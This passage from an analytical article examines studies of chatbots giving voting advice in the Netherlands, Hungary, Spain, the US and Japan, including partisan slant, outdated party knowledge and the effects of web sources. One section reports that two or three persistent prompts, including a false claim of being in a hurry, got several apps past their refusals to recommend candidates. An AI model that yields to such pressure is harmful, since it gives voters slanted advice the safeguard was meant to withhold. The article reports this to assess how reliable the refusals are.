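Supporters of keeping some form of advice point to people whom the traditional tools serve badly. Jianlong Zhu, a doctoral researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that voters who don't understand a statement may click an answer at random, and that a chatbot can explain the terms. In his team's research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using the chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. This doesn't show that they were better informed, and Zhu himself thinks that users should ask about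 parties without asking for a recommendation. A more direct argument for keeping advice is that Gemini found better matches for many German voters.

Political information is hard to separate from voting advice in practice. A user who asks which party wants lower taxes, fewer asylum seekers and more nuclear power has not asked how to vote, but an answer that names one party has much the same effect as voting advice. Refusing all such questions would keep the bias out of a chatbot's answers, but it would also withhold ordinary political information.

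More controlled designs avoid part of this problem. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped develop a chatbot that explains the statements in a voting tool using answers that researchers wrote in advance. That should avoid errors like those Germany's Wahl.Chat made about party positions. A chatbot could also explain each statement and collect the user's answers, then use StemWijzer's published rule instead of the language model to match the user with a party.

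The authority does not rule out voting advice from AI systems, but it says that systems that give such advice should start to meet the European AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy and consistency. The Act applies these requirements to systems *intended* to influence how people vote, so a company could argue that they don't cover a general chatbot. When Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien wrote about the Dutch test, the requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

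Any accuracy standard would have to apply to each party separately. With equal numbers of profiles for 15 parties, a chatbot that never recommended the CDA or ChristenUnie but advised everyone else perfectly would still be right 87 per cent of the time. The regulator could use the profiles from the Dutch test to detect this failure before an election, if it changed the statements often enough that companies couldn't train their models on the answers.

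## Voting advice in Hungary, Spain and the United States in 2026

Chatbots neglected small parties in the Netherlands and, in Hungary, the party that was about to win. In Spain, the assistants that agreed to give advice mostly recommended the governing Socialists. When researchers made two leading models pick a party in the American midterms, they chose opposite ones, although the apps built on them usually declined to choose. Left-leaning questionnaire scores are consistent with the Spanish result and one of the two American ones. The other results may owe more to old training data and web search.

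### A new party in Hungary

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group known as Liberties, tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini about three weeks before Hungary's election of 12 April 2026. Its preliminary report, *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), describes a method similar to the Dutch one. The researchers invented five voters, one for each party with a national list, and gave each voter exactly that party's positions from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application. Each chatbot got each profile 20 times, ten with a request for advice and ten with a request for a percentage match with every party, which made 200 answers in total.

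The preliminary results cover two profiles, one for Fidesz, which had governed for 16 years, and one for Tisza, its main challenger. Each row of the table breaks down ten answers to the direct requests for advice.

| Chatbot and profile | Put the right party first | Mentioned Tisza | Mentioned parties that were not running |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Tisza profile | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| ChatGPT, Fidesz profile | 5 | 1 | 9 |
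| Gemini, Tisza profile | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini, Fidesz profile | 10 | 5 | 9 |

In the final study, ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza in 90 per cent of tests with a detailed Tisza profile, according to Digital Trends. These tests repeated a single profile, so the figure measures how consistently ChatGPT mishandled one set of views. Tisza voters hold many combinations of views, and ChatGPT may have recommended the party more often to some of them. Across both chatbots, 96 per cent of answers named at least one party that was not on the ballot.

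Someone who saw only the table could easily conclude that the chatbots favoured the government. Their advice might even have helped the government in practice, because ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition (DK) as the closest match in half of its answers to the Tisza profile, and polls gave DK no realistic chance of reaching the 5 per cent needed for seats. Tisza nevertheless won by a landslide (Political Capital, 2026), and Liberties does not claim that chatbots affected the result.

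Outdated training data can produce the same pattern without any preference for Fidesz. Tisza became a major party only in 2024, so a model trained mostly on earlier text has learned much about Fidesz but associates the opposition with DK, the Socialists and the liberal Momentum party. It can match a Fidesz voter's views to the correct party, but it matches a Tisza voter's views to the nearest older party, which is always wrong. The errors all fall on one side because the new party is on that side. If a new party had replaced Fidesz on the right instead, the same model would have seemed to favour the opposition.

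The recommendations of absent parties are good evidence for this explanation. An outdated list of parties would explain why a chatbot recommended Momentum, which was not running, and a bias toward Fidesz would not obviously do so. A separate test described by EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, also counts against a general bias toward the government. ChatGPT repeated none of the inaccurate Fidesz campaign claims that the testers put to it, and it made a mistake in one answer about Tisza's claims.

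But outdated information can't be the whole explanation. Gemini mentioned Tisza in seven of its ten answers to the Tisza profile and gave it a percentage in 90 per cent of the matching requests. It therefore had some information about the party, yet it put Tisza first only once. It may have had little information about the party's policies. Prominence probably matters too, because ChatGPT gave a percentage to the Two-Tailed Dog Party, a satirical party that has existed for well over a decade, in only 5 per cent of its answers.

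A left-leaning model might also prefer the centre-left DK to the centre-right Tisza. That preference would not explain why ChatGPT usually left Tisza out, but it could have added to the error. Adding every party's positions to the prompt, as suggested for the Dutch test, would supply the missing information and show whether ChatGPT still favoured DK.

The percentages also varied between answers. For the same Fidesz profile, ChatGPT gave the Socialist party a match of 25 to 35 per cent in one answer and 60 to 70 per cent in another. The formula used by Germany's Wahl-O-Mat would give the same number every time.

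Both chatbots often began by saying they could not tell users how to vote, but then ranked parties or suggested the best match anyway (Simon, *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*). Any refusal rate therefore depends on whether the researcher judges the opening sentence or the whole answer.

### Questions about one issue in Spain

The Spanish study gave the assistants much less information about the voter. Researchers from the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC) and a consultancy wrote 61 questions on the public's main concerns, such as "Which party should I vote for if my main concern is housing?" Between 9 and 11 January 2026, they asked five assistants each question in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, for a total of 1,220 queries. UOC's *Can AI decide how I vote?* summarises the results ahead of the full publication.

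ChatGPT recommended a party in 43.2 per cent of cases and Grok in 35.8 per cent. Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity declined to recommend one more than 90 per cent of the time. Spain's Socialist party, PSOE, received the most recommendations from every assistant and in every language, well ahead of Sumar and Podemos, which are further left. For the three assistants that nearly always declined, this ranking is based on fewer than 25 answers each.

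Parties that appeared often in the answers were not always recommended often. The conservative People's Party (PP) appeared in 96.3 per cent of the answers but had a recommendation score of only 28.2, far behind PSOE. The far-right Vox also appeared often, but its share of explicit recommendations never reached 6 per cent.

This looks more like a left-leaning preference than anything in the Hungarian results. Prominence can't easily explain it, because the PP won the most seats in the 2023 general election and the assistants mentioned it almost every time. The design also leaves more room for a model's own views. A voter who cares about housing may want rent controls or fewer restrictions on builders, and the question leaves this open. A recommendation then has to rest on the model's own judgment of which policy is better, or on a guess about what most people who ask would want.

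But the test has no correct answers, so it can't measure the size of the slant. Spanish writers may associate concerns such as housing and healthcare with the left, and PSOE led the government, so there was more to report about what it had done. PSOE's lead over Sumar and Podemos also suggests that the assistants did not simply choose the party furthest to the left. A fairer test would include each question twice, once from a voter who wants rent controls and once from one who opposes them.

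The language of the question also changed the answers. Answers to questions in Catalan mentioned 4.78 parties on average, compared with 3.82 in Spanish, and more often included the Catalan parties ERC and Junts. This may be a reasonable guess about where the user lives, since someone who writes in Catalan is more likely to have those parties on the ballot.

### Forced choices in the US midterms

Convovo, a company that researches and designs conversational AI, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and state governor before the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026. Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University, leads the company and ran the study. The prompt contained no information about the voter. It told the model to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding".

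IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, chose the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 per cent. They chose the same candidate in fewer than 10 per cent of races. This adds little to the first two figures, because models with those party shares could agree in at most 11 per cent of races if every race were between one Democrat and one Republican.

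As with the IssueBench scores, the percentages show how consistent each preference is, not how strong. Because the prompt did not allow a tie or a refusal, even a mild lean could produce an extreme percentage.

Without a voter's views, there is no best match to compare the models' choices with, so the study doesn't show which model was further from a fair answer. It does show that at least one of them, and probably both, would be a poor adviser for someone who gives no views.

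### The app and the programming interface

Convovo reached the models through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets a developer's software send text to a model and receive its reply. The consumer apps, which use the same kind of model, insert a system prompt, may use stored information about the user, and can direct questions on certain subjects to chosen sources. When Convovo put the same question to the ChatGPT and Grok apps, both declined to recommend anyone.

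OpenAI objected that the study demanded a recommendation through the API, a tool for developers, and did not reflect how people experience ChatGPT. This is a fair objection to the 97 per cent figure, because someone who asks ChatGPT whom to vote for will probably not get a name. The API result is more relevant to products that other companies build on these models, such as the German and Dutch voting aids that ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

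Even the API does not give access to a model without added text. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that each request to Grok contained about 1,240 additional tokens (short pieces of text) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. That is several hundred words, enough for detailed instructions about politics or which sources to use.

Parikh says that simple prompts also got around the apps' refusals and produced choices that largely matched the API results. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, journalists posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and asked five apps for recommendations. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, including a claim that the user was in a hurry, all but Gemini listed candidates who matched the voter's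 stated politics.

These lists show that a model's refusal to answer the first question does not reliably predict what a persistent user will see. They are not evidence of partisan slant, because the liberal voter asked for the most left-leaning candidates, especially on abortion, and the conservative voter also got a list.

Many users don't need to get around a refusal to get help with voting. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a voter in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The app replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Such a comparison can be slanted in the same way as a news summary, even if the app never recommends a candidate.

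*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, tested what users see in their own ChatGPT accounts. Participants from five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that sent questions through their accounts. Before the election, ChatGPT named a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to questions such as who to vote for if the cost of living matters most. About a week after the election, it named a better match in 34 of 616 answers to the same questions asked in the past tense.

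Most of the 34 recommendations favoured Democrats, the same direction as in the API test. Some may have been good matches, though, since the priorities included childcare costs and corporate corruption, on which a Democrat may have had more to offer. The recommendations were equally common with the app's memory of the user on or off.

Memory had a small effect on the answers overall. It moved them towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations before the election and 0.08 afterwards, though only the earlier shift was statistically significant. On a set of news questions, the answers favoured the Democratic side by about 0.9 points on a scale from -3 to +3, both before and after the election. Two language models rated the answers, so part of that figure may reflect where those models set the neutral point.

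Yale University researchers let people talk with the chatbots more freely. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* ("An American Study") reports that nearly 2,500 regular chatbot users from 35 states took part in October 2026, and that 36 per cent asked for help choosing a candidate. When users had not shared their views, only Grok named a candidate with any regularity, in 14 per cent of conversations. Once they had, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent, with Grok and Gemini in between.

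The next table shows how much ChatGPT's behaviour varied between the tests.

| Test | What the user gave | ChatGPT recommended a party or candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, January 2026 | One main concern | 43.2% |
| US before the midterms (CITP) | One main concern | 0.3% |
| US after the midterms (CITP) | One main concern, in the past tense | 5.5% |
| US in October 2026 (Yale) | Their own views, in a conversation | 79% |

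The studies counted recommendations differently, and OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT between January and October, but safeguards for particular elections probably also explain some of the variation. Spain had no national election under way in January, and the American answers became less restrained after the vote. Before the midterms, 78 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit source of official voting information that OpenAI had built into the app, but a week after the vote none did. The CITP researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT reacted to the end of the election or to the past tense of the questions.

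The Yale figure suggests that the user's own views matter even more. A model that knows a voter's positions can match them to the closest candidate, which may seem safer than recommending one to a voter whose views it doesn't know. The Yale researchers did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate or slanted, so it is unknown whether these users got a good match.

The study included only people who already used chatbots every week, so the 36 per cent who asked for help choosing are not a share of all voters. In a Pew Research Center survey that IBTimes UK cites, 8 per cent of American adults had used chatbots for election information, and 40 per cent of those, or about 3 per cent of all adults, wanted help with their choices.

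Chatbots can also mislead these people by getting facts wrong. Demos found factual errors in about a third of chatbot answers on Scotland's election, and an American study by Innovating for the Public Good found errors about voting rules that could make someone lose their vote.

### Search terms and sources

The models in Convovo's main test could search the web, which adds a source of slant that an ordinary questionnaire does not measure. Such a model writes a search query, reads some of the results, and then answers. Its choice of query can determine the recommendation even if every page it reads is accurate. For example, a model that prefers the Democrat's plans on healthcare and the Republican's on crime would recommend the Democrat if it searched for healthcare and the Republican if it searched for crime.

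Parikh found that GPT searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more often for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT also searched more often for the Democratic candidate and sometimes overlooked the Republican, while Grok was more likely to look up both.

The models also cited different outlets. Grok often cited nonpartisan election sites such as Ballotpedia, but it also cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of its answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23 per cent, and Musk's social network X in 41 per cent. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. OpenAI has content partnerships with the last three, so commercial agreements may affect which sources its models use.

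At the request of the news site TechCrunch, Parikh then repeated the test on 30 races without web search. GPT chose Democrats in 24 races and a Republican in one, and declined to choose in the other five. Democrats made up 96 per cent of its choices, almost the same share as with search. Grok declined in 27 races and chose Democrats in the other three. Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is already in its parameters, while Grok's depends on its search terms and sources.

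His conclusion about GPT is well supported, although 30 races are a small sample. His conclusion about Grok is less certain, because Grok declined 27 times out of 30 and three choices are too few to show a lean in either direction. Grok also wrote its own search queries, so a preference in its parameters could affect the result by leading it to search for immigration and crime. The hidden text in the API requests could do the same.

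To help separate these causes, researchers could save the pages each model found for a race, give them to the other model with search turned off, and ask for a recommendation. If Grok chose Democrats after reading GPT's pages, the pages Grok found itself would explain most of its Republican lean. If it still chose Republicans, the lean would have to come from how Grok judges the material or from the hidden instructions.

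*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) studied web sources on a larger scale during Japan's 2026 Lower House election. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models with web search 36,300 invented voter profiles. The voter's stated position on an issue had by far the largest effect on which party the models recommended. When a voter opposed changing the constitution, for example, the models were 37 to 98 percentage points more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, although other left-wing parties also opposed the change.

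Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the sources available to the models. The Communist Party's website and newspaper are open to everyone, while major Japanese news organisations block AI companies from collecting their pages. The models also often treated the party newspaper as independent journalism. This would give the Communists an advantage unrelated to the models' opinions. When the profiles contained no policy views, most of the models that gave advice favoured the governing Liberal Democrats.

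The models' citations only partly fit this explanation. GPT-5 Mini relied most on party websites, which were the main type of source in 42 per cent of its answers. The two versions of Grok relied mainly on national newspapers, yet they moved towards the Communists most strongly on the constitutional question. Their citations during the test can't account for the difference, though the party's open website may still have influenced them through their training text.

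The study isolated the effect of X in Japan by testing Grok 4.1 Fast with ordinary web search and again with X added. With X, the Liberal Democrats lost 1.4 points and the Communists 1.0, while the radical-left party Reiwa gained 1.9. The effect was small and moved the advice slightly to the left. This result doesn't support blaming X for Grok's Republican choices in the United States, but American users may post quite different material, so the experiment would have to be repeated there.

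Campaigns can also shape what a chatbot finds. Digital Trends describes a candidate in Missouri who published a page of questions and answers about himself, after which chatbots began to connect his background with his policies. A questionnaire taken by a chatbot the week before would not predict such a change.

### Earlier versions of Grok

Grok 4.7 has no published questionnaire result, so its recommendations can only be compared with questionnaire results from earlier versions. The table combines scores from earlier sections with results from *LLMs as voting advice machines*, which tested how models match American voters with the two main parties.

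| Version | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Political Compass Test | Economic score of -0.44 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Political Compass Test | Economic score of +3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Matching voters with parties | 45% Democratic, 48% Republican, 7% refused |
| Grok 4.3 | Choosing between US policies | +3.0, where Mitt Romney scores +9.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | Forced choice in nearly 500 races | 92% Republican |

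A forced choice exaggerates small leans, so Grok 4.3's moderate score of +3.0 is compatible with Grok 4.7 choosing Republicans 92 per cent of the time. On the scale used for Grok 4.3, Joe Biden scores -9.4, so a model at +3.0 is about 12 points from Biden and 6.5 from Romney. If it always chose the closer of two such candidates, it would choose the Republican every time. The same reasoning applies to GPT-5.5, which scored -8.0, and its successor, which chose Democrats 97 per cent of the time.

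The change of version makes this agreement weak evidence. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast have similar names, but their scores differ by more than three points on the same economic scale and fall on opposite sides of zero, so the score of Grok 4.3 does not reliably indicate what Grok 4.7 would score. A model that scores -0.44 has almost no lean for a forced choice to exaggerate.

Other reports on earlier versions are just as mixed. In a Washington Post test of June 2026, Grok gave left-leaning answers 40 per cent of the time and right-leaning ones 33 per cent, compared with 80 and 3 per cent for ChatGPT, according to The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*. In November 2025, a writer for the conservative site PJ Media (2025) submitted sample ballots to Grok, which recommended voting with the Democrats. This is a single anecdote, but it is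 consistent with the Spanish study two months later, in which Grok recommended PSOE more often than any other party.

Grok 4.1 Fast both took the questionnaire and advised voters, so its results avoid the version problem. It scored clearly to the right on economics, but it split its recommendations almost evenly between the parties, and in Japan it recommended the Communists to voters with left-wing views. Both tests of its advice gave it the voter's views, whereas Convovo gave Grok 4.7 none. A model's own lean probably has more influence when it has no information about the voter, so Grok 4.1 Fast might also have chosen mostly Republicans under Convovo's prompt.
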